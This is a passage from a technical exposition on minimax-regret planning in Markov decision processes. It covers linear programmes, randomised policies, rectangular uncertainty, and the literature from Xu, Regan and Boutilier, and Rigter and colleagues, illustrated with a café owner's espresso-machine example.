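where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The first sum runs over the actions in s′, and the second over all states and actions. The left-hand side counts visits to s′, and the right-hand side counts the ways of arriving there. As Grand-Clément shows, any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the occupancy measure of some policy. They form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the occupancy measures of the stationary deterministic policies.

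Around 1960, Manne, d'Epenoux and Derman formulated Markov decision processes as linear programmes, which are problems of optimising a linear function subject to linear constraints. Maximising V over the polytope is one such programme. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, which gives another proof that a known process has an optimal deterministic policy.

The planner can recover a stationary policy from an occupancy measure by dividing the count for each action by the total for its state:

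π(a|s) = f(s,a) / Σ f(s,b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. If f came from a policy with memory, the recovered policy has the same f and therefore the same value under every reward function. A lottery's occupancy measure is the weighted average of the occupancy measures of its policies, so the same conversion works for lotteries. Only the expected values have to agree. A fair lottery between always servicing a worn machine and never servicing it leaves the machine worn for good half the time, whereas the equivalent stationary policy will sooner or later service it.

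The conversion requires averaging counts, and it is easy to average action probabilities by mistake. Suppose one policy reaches state s with probability 0.9 and takes action a there, while another reaches s with probability 0.1 and takes action b. There is no discounting, and neither policy visits s more than once. A fair lottery between them takes a in s with probability 0.45 and b in s with probability 0.05, so the equivalent stationary policy chooses a in s with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. This is also the probability that the lottery picked the first policy, given that the process has reached s.

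A planner who averaged the two policies state by state would choose a in s with probability 0.5. If, before s, the policies differ only in their first action, which determines the chance of reaching s, this planner also reaches s half the time, and so reaches s and takes each action there with probability 0.25. The averaged policy's value can be very different from the lottery's.

### Minimax regret as a linear programme

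Suppose the café owner no longer knows what a worn machine earns. It may earn 1 per season if customers notice the weaker coffee, or 7 if they do not. She knows everything else, and she has to choose a policy that she cannot revise once the takings come in. The best policy is to service a worn machine if it earns 1 and never to service it if it earns 7.

| Policy for a worn machine | Runs while sound | Runs while worn | Services while worn | Regret if a worn machine earns 1 | Regret if it earns 7 |
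|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always service | 1.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 2 |
| Never service | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Service with probability 3/8 | 1.47 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Service with probability 1/2 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

A fair lottery between the first two policies has a regret of 1 in both scenarios, which is the minimax regret. The equivalent stationary policy services a worn machine with probability 3/8, not 1/2, because the machine spends more time worn under the policy that never services it. Using 1/2, the average of the two policies' action probabilities, would raise the largest regret from 1 to 1.25.

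For k reward scenarios, the planner first solves k ordinary decision processes to find the benchmarks B(1), …, B(k). The linear programme is then to choose f and a number d so as to

minimise d

subject to B(m) − Σ rₘ(s,a) f(s,a) ≤ d for each scenario m,

together with the balance equations and f(s,a) ≥ 0. Here rₘ is the reward function in scenario m. At the optimum, d is the minimax regret, and dividing the counts gives the policy. The programme needs the same balance equations in every scenario, so it does not cover scenarios that differ in their transition probabilities.

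Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, proves that some stationary policy attains the minimax regret even when the planner may choose among all randomised policies with memory. The result depends on Xu's assumption that the planner cannot adapt to the rewards as they arrive. Because the transitions are known, the history of states and actions gives no information about the rewards, so remembering it does not help.

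The linear programme also limits how much the policy has to randomise. Suppose there are n states, all of which the optimal policy can reach. The programme then has n balance equations and k regret constraints. If a linear programme with non-negative variables has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive variables than constraints, so some optimal solution here has at most n + k positive variables. If the minimax regret is above zero, one of these is d, which leaves at most n + k − 1 positive counts. Each state has at least one positive count, for an action the policy takes there, so at most k − 1 are left for additional actions. Some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most k − 1 states.

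If the policy cannot reach some states, their balance equations contain only zeros and can be removed, and the same count applies to the rest. If the minimax regret is zero, the optimal policy is a lottery over deterministic policies that all have zero regret in every scenario, so any one of them is also optimal.

With two scenarios, one randomised state is enough, however many states the process has, and the policy chooses between only two actions there. The espresso machine fits this pattern. With more scenarios, the extra actions may all fall in a single state. If a machine has one of three faults, and each of three repairs is worth 1 for its own fault and 0 otherwise, the minimax-regret choice gives each repair probability 1/3, which uses both of the extra actions the bound allows. A problem may also have optimal policies that randomise in more than k − 1 states. The simplex method, the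 classic procedure for linear programmes, finds a policy within the bound because it moves from corner to corner, but some other methods may not.

The same counting argument applies to constrained Markov decision processes, in which the planner knows all the parameters but must keep certain expected totals, such as cost or risk, within limits. With K limits, the linear programme has n + K constraints and no variable d, so some optimal policy randomises in at most K states. For example, if a worn machine is certain to earn 3, always servicing it would use an expected discounted total of 0.4 services. If the owner's contract covers only 0.2, her best policy is again to service a worn machine with probability 3/8. This gives a value of about 15.67, compared with 16 without the limit and 15.33 with no services. The limit cuts across an edge of the polytope and creates a new corner partway along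 it. A minimax-regret problem has k such cuts, but the planner also chooses d, which sets how tight they are, so the bound on the number of randomised states is one lower.

The programme also yields the least favourable prior, which is given by the weights (dual variables) on the regret constraints. For the espresso machine, this prior gives each scenario a probability of 1/2. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so a planner with a prior over rewards only needs to solve one decision process with the average rewards. Under this prior, a worn machine earns 4 on average, which makes running and servicing it equally good.

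### Adversaries and comparisons, 2003 to 2009

In 2003 Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum studied planning when an adversary chooses the costs after seeing the planner's policy. Their running example was a robot crossing an area where an adversary places sensors. If the robot always takes the same route, the adversary can put the sensors along it, so the planner may do better to choose among routes at random.

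The double-oracle method uses guaranteed value, not regret, as its criterion. It keeps a short list of policies and a short list of cost functions, and solves the small game between them. It then adds the planner's best policy against the adversary's current mixture of cost functions, and the adversary's best cost function against the planner's current mixture of policies. The method stops when neither addition improves on the current solution. Finding the planner's best policy only requires solving an ordinary decision process with known costs, so the method can handle a huge number of policies without listing them.

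Xu turned to regret in his thesis at McGill University and published part of that work in 2009 with his supervisor, Shie Mannor. He was interested in planners whom others judge by comparison. For an investment fund that aims to beat the market, for example, the same growth can count as a success or a failure depending on how the market did. Xu calls regret in the sense used so far "parametric regret".

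His example has two actions, one with a reward between 0 and 3 and the other with a reward between 1 and 2. Maximin value selects the second action, which guarantees 1. Its regret reaches 2 when it earns 1 and the first action would have earned 3. The first action's largest regret is also 2. Choosing between them with equal probability lowers the largest regret to 1.

Xu also considered a planner who has a probability distribution over the rewards but dislikes variation in regret as well as a high average. Suppose the café owner thinks that the two possible earnings of a worn machine are equally likely. Always servicing it, never servicing it and servicing it with probability 3/8 all have an average regret of 1. The first two policies have a regret of 0 in one scenario and 2 in the other, a variance of 1, while the randomised policy has a regret of 1 in both. A planner who puts any weight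 on this variance strictly prefers to randomise, even though she has a prior. The variance is measured between scenarios and excludes the randomness within each one. Xu showed that minimising a weighted sum of the mean and variance is a convex quadratic programme in f, which a computer can solve efficiently.

Parametric regret differs from regret in online learning, where the planner receives feedback and can improve. Yu, Mannor and Shimkin (2009), in *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes*, studied a process in which the rewards may change every period and the planner sees them after each action. They compared the planner's average reward with that of the best stationary policy in hindsight. Their algorithm periodically adds random noise to the average of the rewards seen so far, then spends a long interval following the best policy for that noisy average. The average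 regret tends to zero if the rewards do not depend on the planner's past actions and no policy can leave the process stuck in one part of the state space. The café owner receives no such feedback before she commits, so her regret of 1 does not shrink.

### Why ranges of rewards make the problem hard

The linear programme handles a list of scenarios easily, but planners often know only a range for each reward. For a fixed policy, regret is a convex function of the rewards, because the benchmark is the largest of a set of linear functions and the policy's own value is linear. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. Xu therefore notes that the linear programme works, with one constraint per corner, when the set of possible rewards has few corners. But N separate ranges produce 2ᴺ corners. A problem with ten states and five actions in each state has 50 rewards, which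 produce more than 10¹⁵ corners.

The largest regret is also convex in f, so a planner who keeps making small improvements to f cannot get stuck at a policy that is only locally best. Finding the largest regret of a given policy is harder, because it means maximising a convex function of the rewards, which can have many local maxima.

Suppose the owner services a worn machine with probability 3/8, and a worn machine may earn anything from 1 to 7. Her regret is 0 if it earns 4, and rises to 1 if it earns 1 or 7. A search for the highest regret that starts at 3 and moves uphill ends at 1, and one that starts at 5 ends at 7. These two peaks are equally high, but with many uncertain rewards there can be a vast number of peaks of different heights, and a local search may miss the highest. Maximin value avoids this difficulty because nature then minimises V, which is linear in the rewards and includes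 no benchmark.

Xu proved that when linear inequalities describe the possible rewards, it is NP-complete to decide whether nature can make a given policy's regret at least 1. Decades of research have produced no method that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case.

In his proof, the policy being tested always earns −1. The alternative leads to n states with two actions each. In state i, one action earns −xᵢ and the other −(1 − xᵢ), where nature chooses xᵢ between 0 and 1. The better action earns 0 if xᵢ is 0 or 1, and less otherwise. The regret therefore reaches 1 only if nature can set every xᵢ to 0 or 1 while respecting the inequalities that link them. Deciding whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution made up of zeros and ones is a standard hard problem.

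That proof relies on inequalities that link the rewards to one another, but the problem is also hard when each reward varies independently within its own range. This follows from the NP-hardness of the maximum-cut problem, which asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every NP-complete problem.

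Each link gets an arrow, and a decision process starts at one of the n points, each equally likely. The planner chooses "out" or "in". "Out" leads with probability 1/D to each link whose arrow leaves the point, and "in" leads with probability 1/D to each link whose arrow enters it, where D is the largest number of links at any point. With the remaining probability, the process ends with no reward. Each link gives a reward between −1 and 1, independently of the others, and the process then ends.

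A planner who tosses a fair coin at every point reaches each link with probability 1/(nD). A deterministic policy reaches a link with the same probability if it makes the same choice at both ends, and with either twice that probability or zero if its choices differ. Nature can then set the reward to 1 on the links this policy reaches more often and to −1 on those it never reaches. Each link between a point where the policy chooses "out" and one where it chooses "in" therefore adds γ/(nD) to the coin-tosser's regret. The largest regret is γ/(nD) times the number of links in a maximum cut, so computing it would solve the maximum-cut problem.

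The coin toss is also the minimax policy in this example, by the same symmetry argument as for the two-armed bandit. Swapping "out" and "in" everywhere and reversing the sign of every reward leaves the problem unchanged, and a fair lottery between any policy and its mirror image has the same occupancy measure as the coin toss. The best policy is therefore easy to identify, but no known method computes its regret quickly for every network.

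Ranges of costs are easier to handle in problems such as finding the shortest route, where a solution either uses a road or does not. In *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Mastin, Jaillet and Chin (2014) consider combinatorial problems that can be solved in polynomial time when the costs are known. The minimax-regret versions of most of these problems are NP-hard if the planner must pick a single solution, but all of them can be solved in polynomial time if the planner may randomise, whether the possible costs are given as a list of scenarios or as independent ranges.

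The ranges are manageable there because nature can set each road's cost separately. For any given probability that the planner uses a road, nature gives the road its lowest possible cost if the benchmark route includes it and its highest if not. Each road then adds one fixed amount to the regret if it is in the benchmark route and another if it is not, so finding the worst case is another shortest-route problem. In a decision process, how often the benchmark policy collects a reward can vary by degrees and depends on several decisions together. In the network example, whether nature should set a link's reward high or low depends on the choices at both ends. Mastin and colleagues also prove that their own problems become NP-hard again when the uncertainty set can be any convex set.

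### Searching for the worst rewards

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, which Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier first presented in 2009, addresses the problem when the planner can ask the user questions. An organisation can often estimate transition probabilities from data, but rewards depend on what the user wants, and people struggle to quantify their preferences. Regan and Boutilier therefore start with a range for each reward, compute a minimax-regret policy, and use it to decide what to ask next.

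They compute the policy by constraint generation, which starts with few or no regret constraints and adds others only as needed. The procedure alternates between two steps.

1. Solve the linear programme with the constraints generated so far. Its value d is a lower bound on the minimax regret, because nature has only a few reward functions to choose from.
2. Find the reward function that gives the resulting policy its largest regret. This regret is an upper bound on the minimax regret. If it equals d, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, add a constraint for this reward function and return to the first step.

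Suppose a worn espresso machine may earn anything from 1 to 7, and the search starts with the policy of always servicing it. That policy's regret is largest, at 2, when the reward is 7. With only the constraint for that reward, the linear programme's solution is never to service, with d = 0. The regret of never servicing is largest, again at 2, when the reward is 1. With both constraints, the solution is to service with probability 3/8, with d = 1. This policy's largest regret over the whole range is also 1, so the search ends after generating two constraints.

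The second step contains the hard part of the problem. Regan and Boutilier write it as a mixed-integer programme, a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a given f, the programme chooses the rewards r, the benchmark policy's values V and a variable I(s,a) for each state and action so as to maximise Σ p₀(s)V(s) − Σ r(s,a)f(s,a). The variable I(s,a) is 1 if the benchmark policy takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. The main constraint is

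V(s) ≤ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) + M·(1 − I(s,a)),

where M is a large constant. For the action that the benchmark takes, the last term is zero, so V(s) cannot exceed that action's score. For the other actions, M is large enough to make the constraint irrelevant. Xu uses a very similar programme.

The exact method was practical only for small problems. On random processes with five actions, computing time grew faster than linearly with the number of states. However, in 20 random processes with ten states each, the gap between the lower and upper bounds shrank mostly in the first iterations, so a planner who can accept an approximate answer could stop early.

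Regan and Boutilier also tried a faster version that lets the variables I(s,a) take fractional values. The rewards it finds are possible but may not be the worst, so the result can understate the minimax regret. The average error was well under 10 per cent, and the error in a given policy's largest regret did not grow with the number of states.

In the main experiments, a simulated user answered questions of the form "is this reward at least b?", where b was the midpoint of the reward's current range, so each answer halved that range. One strategy always asked about the reward with the widest range. The other multiplied the width of each range by the reward's occupancy measure, under either the current policy or nature's benchmark policy, and asked about the reward with the largest product. It therefore concentrated on rewards that at least one of the two policies would collect often.

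On random processes with 50 unknown rewards, the second strategy reduced the largest regret to zero, which proved the policy optimal, after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was already close to optimal for the user's true rewards after fewer than 50. At the end, the ranges still had 67.8 per cent of their original total length, so most of the uncertainty about the rewards did not affect the choice of policy. The widest-range strategy left only 15.6 per cent but reduced regret more slowly. Planning and choosing questions by minimax regret even gave higher guaranteed values than using maximin value, except in the earliest stages, although maximin policies took much less time to compute.

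A second experiment divided three units of computing resource between two servers with changing demand. The process had 90 states and 10 actions, and the faster version completed each regret calculation in under 3 seconds. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. These covered about 12 per cent of the 900 state-action pairs, compared with 68 per cent when maximin value guided the questions. The faster version can understate the largest regret, but the experimenters could directly check the regret under the user's true rewards, and this also fell almost to zero.

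Another approach reduces the number of policies that the planner and nature have to consider. A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one possible reward function. The espresso machine has four stationary deterministic policies, but the two that service a sound machine are never optimal, so only two are nondominated. Xu showed that there is always a minimax-regret policy that is a lottery over nondominated policies. If a lottery included a policy that did worse than some alternative under every possible reward function, replacing it with that alternative would lower the regret under all of them.

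The benchmark policy is also always nondominated. When the benchmark is fixed at one nondominated policy, finding the worst rewards is an ordinary linear programme. Xu combined these programmes, one for each nondominated policy, into a single programme that gives the lottery's weights directly and has no integer variables. Its size depends on the number of nondominated policies.

Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, adapted the Witness method to find nondominated policies. Witness came from research on partially observable processes, in which the planner sees only imperfect signals of the state. In that setting, each plan's value is a linear function of the planner's beliefs, much as a policy's value here is a linear function of the rewards. Witness searches for a point at which some missing plan beats every plan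 on the current list, and adds that plan. Regan and Boutilier found that using a small subset of the nondominated policies could greatly speed up the computation and still closely approximate the minimax regret.

The full set is often too large to be useful, so Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, kept only a manageable number of policies and added or removed some as the user's answers narrowed the reward ranges. They also gave an algorithm that builds the set step by step and bounds the error whenever the planner stops it.

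## Uncertain transition probabilities and independent parameters, 2005 to 2026

The linear programme for uncertain rewards does not work when the transition probabilities are uncertain, because each scenario then has its own balance equations. In 2005, researchers studying maximin value avoided this difficulty by assuming that different parts of the model vary independently. Under that assumption, a planner who maximises guaranteed value does not need to randomise, but one who minimises the largest regret may still need to.

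### Rectangularity and guaranteed value

Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, studied processes in which the parameters of each state-action pair can take any values in that pair's own set, regardless of the parameters elsewhere. Such uncertainty is called (s,a)-rectangular because, when two parameters vary independently within their own ranges, the possible combinations of their values fill a rectangle.

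The highest guaranteed value from each state then satisfies a Bellman equation with one extra step,

v(s) = max over a of min over U(s,a) of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ],

where U(s,a) contains the possible rewards and transition probabilities for action a in state s.

Suppose the café owner's espresso machine again earns 10 when sound and 3 when worn, with a discount factor of 1/2, but she knows only ranges for the transition probabilities. A sound machine becomes worn after a season's running with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, and a service restores a worn machine with a probability between 1/2 and 1. In the worst case these probabilities are 3/4 and 1/2, which give guaranteed values of 14 for a sound machine and 6 for a worn one. When the machine is worn, running it is worth 3 + ½·6 = 6 and servicing it is worth ½(½·14 + ½·6) = 5, so the owner never services it.

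If she randomises, nature can set both actions to their worst scores at once, so her guaranteed score is a weighted average of 6 and 5. Each action again has a single score in each state, so the averaging argument for a known process applies and some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. Whether nature moves before or after seeing the draw also makes no difference, because the worst parameters for one action do not depend on the other action's parameters.

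In 2013 Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem published results for a weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, which keeps the states independent but lets one unknown fact affect several actions in the same state. The two repairs are an example, since a single fault determines both payoffs. The repairs can no longer have their worst payoffs at the same time, and the owner guarantees 5.2 by choosing a with probability 0.2, compared with 4 from b alone. If the set of possible parameters is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, some stationary policy is still optimal, but it may have to randomise.

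When one unknown fact affects several states, the planner may also need memory. Suppose the espresso machine rattles before a pump fault stops it and hisses before a valve fault does, but the state at the time of the repair does not record the noise. An owner who remembers the noise orders the right repair and guarantees 6, while one who forgets it can guarantee only 5.2. Remembering the noise would not help if nature could choose it separately from the fault.

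| Uncertainty | What one unknown fact may affect | What the planner needs for maximin value |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | One action in one state | A stationary deterministic policy |
| s-rectangular and convex | Several actions in one state | A stationary policy, possibly randomised |
| General | Several states | Possibly memory as well |

Assuming that parameters are independent makes the computation fast, but the assumption is often false. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of a vehicle crossing an ocean with unknown currents, where the current at one point indicates the current nearby. A planner who treats the two as independent prepares for combinations that cannot occur, and so may be too cautious.

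### Independent payoffs and regret

Suppose the two repairs have the same possible payoffs as before, but the payoffs now vary independently. Repair a yields 10 or 2, and repair b yields 4 or 6, so there are four scenarios. The owner chooses a with probability p.

| Payoff of a | Payoff of b | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6(1 − p) |
| 10 | 6 | 4(1 − p) |
| 2 | 4 | 2p |
| 2 | 6 | 4p |

Under maximin value, the worst case is 2 for a and 4 for b, so the owner chooses b outright. Under minimax regret, only the first and last rows matter, because the regrets in the other two never exceed theirs. These rows are the two scenarios of the original problem, so the owner still chooses a with probability 0.6 and has a largest regret of 2.4. She has to randomise even though the uncertainty is (s,a)-rectangular.

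Randomising can lower the owner's maximum regret because a repair's payoff affects her regret in two ways. If she orders b, her regret is largest when b pays little, but if she orders a, it is largest when b pays a lot, because b is then the benchmark. No single scenario maximises her regret in both cases, so the worst scenario depends on the probabilities with which she orders each repair.

The toss would not help the owner against an opponent who sees its result before setting the payoffs. If the toss picked a, the opponent would set payoffs of 2 for a and 6 for b, for a regret of 4. If it picked b, the opponent would set payoffs of 10 for a and 4 for b, for a regret of 6. The expected regret would be 4p + 6(1 − p), so the owner would do best to choose a outright. The order of moves made no difference to guaranteed value, but here it changes the minimax regret from 2.4 to 4. The right figure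 for the owner is 2.4, because a part that has already failed cannot react to the toss.

A single decision remains easy to solve however many actions it has. For each possible benchmark, the worst scenario sets that action's payoff to its maximum and every other payoff to its minimum. Let action c pay between l(c) and u(c), and let the planner choose it with probability x(c). The largest regret d is then the smallest number that satisfies

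d ≥ (1 − x(b))·u(b) − Σ x(c)·l(c) for every action b,

where the sum runs over the actions other than b. With N actions, this is a linear programme with N regret constraints, although N separate ranges have 2ᴺ corners.

Minimising the largest regret over many seasons also requires randomising for the espresso machine with unknown wear and unknown service quality. Never servicing a worn machine has a largest regret of about 0.67, which occurs when a service would always have worked. Always servicing it also has a largest regret of about 0.67, which occurs when the machine wears fast and half the services fail. A stationary policy that services a worn machine with probability 0.41 has a largest regret of about 0.31. An owner who maximises guaranteed value never services the machine and gains nothing from randomising.

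With uncertain rewards, the worst scenario is always at a corner of the set, but with uncertain transitions it need not be. If the owner never services the machine and a service would always have worked, her regret is 0.58 when the machine wears with probability 1/4 and 0.55 when it wears with probability 3/4, but it peaks at 0.67 when the probability is about 0.45. Regret is lower at both ends because a service helps less when the machine rarely needs one or soon needs another.

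Engelen and colleagues give an example in which the largest loss occurs at an irrational probability. One uncertain step leads to a goal with probability 1 − x and to a side state with probability x. From the side state, one policy goes back and tries again, while another gives up. With a discount factor of 1/2 and a goal worth 2, giving up loses x(1 − x)/(4 − x) compared with trying again. A planner who checks only the ends of the range would find no loss, because the process never enters the side state at x = 0 and a second attempt is certain to fail at x = 1. The loss is largest at x = 4 − 2√3, about 0.54.

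### Sampled scenarios and myopic regret

In *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues extend minimax regret to problems where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are uncertain and may depend on one another. They randomly sample complete scenarios and look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the sample. The process has a fixed number of periods, and the policy may depend on the state and the period but not on earlier events.

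The problem is difficult because, in each scenario, the value of a state is the sum over actions a of π(a|s) times the value of taking a, and both factors are variables of the optimisation. For a deterministic policy, π(a|s) is 0 or 1, so the problem can be written exactly as a mixed-integer programme, with a large constant to switch the relevant constraints on and off, as in Regan and Boutilier's programme for the worst rewards.

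Ahmed and colleagues note that the best policy in general is randomised, and they handle that case by approximation. They use the identity

πv = ((v + π)/2)² − ((v − π)/2)²

and replace each square by a chain of straight segments. The error shrinks as the segments become shorter, at the price of a larger programme.

Two refinements keep the programme small. The planner can delete an action if another action's lowest possible value is at least as high as the first action's highest possible value in every sampled scenario. The planner cannot delete an action just because it is optimal in no scenario, since it may still be a good compromise. The planner can also generate many scenarios and keep a few whose best actions in each state differ as much as possible. The tests included a rescue problem on a four-by-four grid with five periods, in which the obstacles and rewards on each sampled map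 depended on one another.

Ahmed and colleagues could not find a way to exploit independence for minimax regret, so they proposed a substitute, cumulative expected regret. It adds up, over the periods, how far each action's immediate reward falls short of the highest available in the current state. If the parameters of different states and periods are independent, the planner can minimise the maximum cumulative expected regret by working backwards from the last period, solving one small linear programme for each state and period. This method took under a minute on the largest problems, while the others took up to 15 minutes.

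Each of these small programmes chooses a probability for every action, so the method still randomises. For the two repairs, where there are no later steps to consider, it gives the correct probability of 0.6.

When actions have later consequences, the substitute can be badly wrong. In the espresso machine example with known parameters, suppose a worn machine earns 3 and a service always works. Running a worn machine brings in more this season than servicing it, so under the substitute each service carries a penalty of 3 and running the machine carries none. The best policy, always servicing a worn machine, therefore has a total penalty of 1.2, while never servicing it has a penalty of zero despite a true regret of 0.67. The substitute agrees with regret if the highest immediate reward is the same in every state, because a policy that always takes the highest immediate reward is then also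 best in the long run.

Rigter later found that the substitute performed poorly in tests on three kinds of problem. He also describes a policy-iteration method from the same group, which works with true regret but finds only a locally optimal policy and requires a finite horizon.

### Regret one step at a time

*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* replaces the myopic charge with an exact one. The gap of an action is the best value attainable from the current state minus the action's score, both calculated for the scenario in question. For a fixed policy in a fixed scenario, regret satisfies

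reg(s) = Σ π(a|s)·[ gap(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)·reg(s′) ].

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes state the equation for undiscounted costs in a process that ends when it reaches a goal, but the same argument covers discounted rewards. Unrolling the equation cancels the best values of the intermediate states and leaves the best value at the start minus the policy's own value. For the espresso machine with known parameters, running a worn machine has a gap of 8 − 7 = 1. An owner who never services the machine runs it worn for an expected discounted total of 0.67 seasons, so her regret is 0.67 × 1 = 0.67, which equals the best value, 16, minus her policy's value, 15.33.

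To find a minimax policy, the three authors let nature choose a new scenario at every step to maximise the sum of the current gap and the future regret. They argued that this gives the exact minimax regret under (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty, because fixing the parameters of one state-action pair does not restrict the choice for any other pair. Citing Iyengar's work on guaranteed value, they added that "deterministic stationary policies suffice" for problems of this form.

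The two independent repairs contradict that remark. The recursion lets nature choose the worst scenario for each action separately, as an opponent who sees the outcome of the randomisation would, so the recursion selects *a* without randomising. Deterministic policies suffice against such an opponent, but not when the payoffs are fixed and unknown.

The authors have since withdrawn the exactness claim. Footnotes in the version reprinted in Rigter's thesis call it incorrect and refer to a corrigendum, which explains that the method is only approximate even when the parameters are independent. The abstract on the publisher's page still contains the original claim. The corrigendum does not mention randomising, so the remark about deterministic policies remains uncorrected.

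The acknowledged error concerns the benchmark. At each step, the method computes the best value attainable from the next state under the scenario that is worst for the current step. Nature can then choose a different scenario when the process reaches that state, so the same unknown quantity can take two values in one calculation.

Suppose the café owner can rent out her café for the season for either 1 or 4. If she opens it instead, she can serve the usual blend, which earns 2, or a new blend, which earns either 0 or 4. The rent and the new blend's earnings are independent, and there is no discounting.

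- If she rents the café out, her largest regret is 3. It occurs when the rent is 1 and the new blend would have earned 4.
- If she opens and serves the usual blend, her largest regret is 2. The rent or the new blend might have brought in 4, but she could not have had both.

The recursion adds a regret of 2 for opening, because the rent may be 4 while the new blend earns 0, in which case an open café earns only 2. It adds another 2 for serving the usual blend, because the new blend may earn 4. The total for opening is therefore 4, so the recursion selects renting, which has a total of 3. The best deterministic plan is in fact to open and serve the usual blend. If the owner may randomise, she can reduce the largest regret further, to 12/7 (about 1.71), by renting with probability 4/7 and otherwise opening with the new blend.

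Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes also proposed a remedy for dependent parameters. The planner commits to a plan for n steps at a time, and the scenario stays fixed during those steps. With n = 2, the café calculation covers both decisions together and gives the correct regret of 2. In general, the calculated regret is an upper bound on the true largest regret, and multiplying n by a whole number never raises the lowest bound the method can achieve. However, each plan requires solving a mixed-integer programme that grows quickly with n.

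They tested the method on treatment plans for patients who respond differently to the same treatments, on rescue missions across a grid with unknown swamps and obstacles, and on an underwater glider in the Norwegian Sea. For the glider, the 12 scenarios were hourly ocean-current forecasts for a single day. Longer plans led to lower regret. On the rescue and glider problems, randomised plans did better than deterministic ones of the same length, but they took so much longer to compute that the authors recommended longer deterministic plans instead. An exact programme for the best stationary deterministic policy also gave good results, but it could not solve the treatment problems within ten minutes. Where it did finish, longer plans did better, which the authors attribute to the plans having some memory. The acknowledged error does not affect these results, because the parameters in all three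 problems were dependent.

### Regret against a baseline policy

The corrigendum cites a 2016 theorem by Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, Marek Petrik and Yinlam Chow, which states that finding the largest regret of a given policy is NP-hard even when the parameters are independent. Engelen and colleagues point out that the original proof restricted the policies, and they prove the result without that restriction. An exact recursion of the kind proposed in 2021 therefore cannot be fast on every problem unless all NP-complete problems can be solved quickly.

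Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow were interested in safe policy improvement. An organisation already has a baseline policy and will replace it only with one that is guaranteed to do at least as well. The planner maximises the smallest improvement over all scenarios,

max over π of min over m of [ V(π,m) − V(baseline,m) ].

The comparison is now with a fixed policy instead of the best policy in hindsight, but the objective is still a difference between two values that may depend on the same unknown parameters.

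Randomising can help here too, even if the baseline is deterministic and only one number is uncertain. Suppose the café owner now opens her terrace whenever the weather allows, which is half the time. An open terrace brings in X, which may be anything from −1 to 1. She could cover the terrace and open it every day, or close it for good and rent out the furniture. Each alternative brings in an extra 0.6 for certain.

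Covering the terrace improves on the baseline by 0.6 + X/2, and closing it by 0.6 − X/2, so each guarantees an improvement of only 0.1. A fair coin toss between them uses the terrace as often as the baseline does, so X cancels and the expected improvement is 0.6 in every scenario. As the certain extra of 0.6 is reduced towards 0.5, the best guarantee without randomising falls towards zero, while the guarantee with the toss falls only towards 0.5. The ratio of the randomised guarantee to the best deterministic one therefore has no upper limit across problems.

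### Fresh draws and single lotteries

The conversion of a lottery over policies into an equivalent stationary policy fails when the scenarios have different transition probabilities.

Suppose the café owner orders from one of two suppliers each season. A delivery from supplier a earns her 1 and a delivery from supplier b earns her 1/2, and she then orders again. If the chosen supplier does not deliver, she earns nothing and the café closes for good. Each supplier is either reliable or unreliable, independently of the other. The discount factor is 1/2.

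If she follows a stationary policy that chooses a with probability x, her regret depends on which supplier is reliable.

- If only a is reliable, the best value is 2. Her own value V satisfies V = x(1 + V/2), so her regret is 4(1 − x)/(2 − x).
- If only b is reliable, the best value is 1. Her own value is (1 − x)/(1 + x), so her regret is 2x/(1 + x).

Her regret is 1 − x if both suppliers are reliable and zero if neither is. The largest regret is minimised when the two listed expressions are equal, which gives x² + 2x − 2 = 0. The solution is x = √3 − 1, or about 0.73, with a largest regret of about 0.845. Always choosing a, the better of the two stationary deterministic policies, has a largest regret of 1. The answer does not change if each supplier delivers with an unknown probability between 0 and 1.

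The optimal probability is irrational, although every number in the problem is a simple fraction. A linear programme with rational data has a rational solution if it has any, so no such programme can give this probability exactly. Engelen and colleagues show that, in general, finding the best randomised policy under (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty is at least as hard as deciding which of two sums of square roots is larger, a problem for which no fast method is known.

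In this example, the owner does better by drawing a supplier once, a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3, and never switching. Her regret is then 2 × 1/3 if only a is reliable and 1 × 2/3 if only b is, so her largest regret is 2/3, compared with 0.845 for the best stationary policy. The stationary policy draws again after every delivery, so an owner who has found a reliable supplier keeps risking the other one. No policy can do better than 2/3, because under a prior that gives probability 1/3 to "only a is reliable" and 2/3 to "only b is reliable", either first order alone has an expected regret of 2/3.

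No stationary policy can replace the lottery, because the stationary policy with the same occupancy measure depends on whether a or b is reliable, which the owner does not know. If only a is reliable, the lottery's expected discounted number of orders is 4/3 from a and 1/3 from b, so the equivalent stationary policy would choose a with probability 0.8. If only b is reliable, both numbers are 2/3, so it would choose a with probability 0.5.

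A randomised policy with memory can still replace the lottery, because Wald's conversion, like Kuhn's theorem, does not depend on the transition probabilities. Here the converted policy chooses the first order at random and then keeps repeating it.

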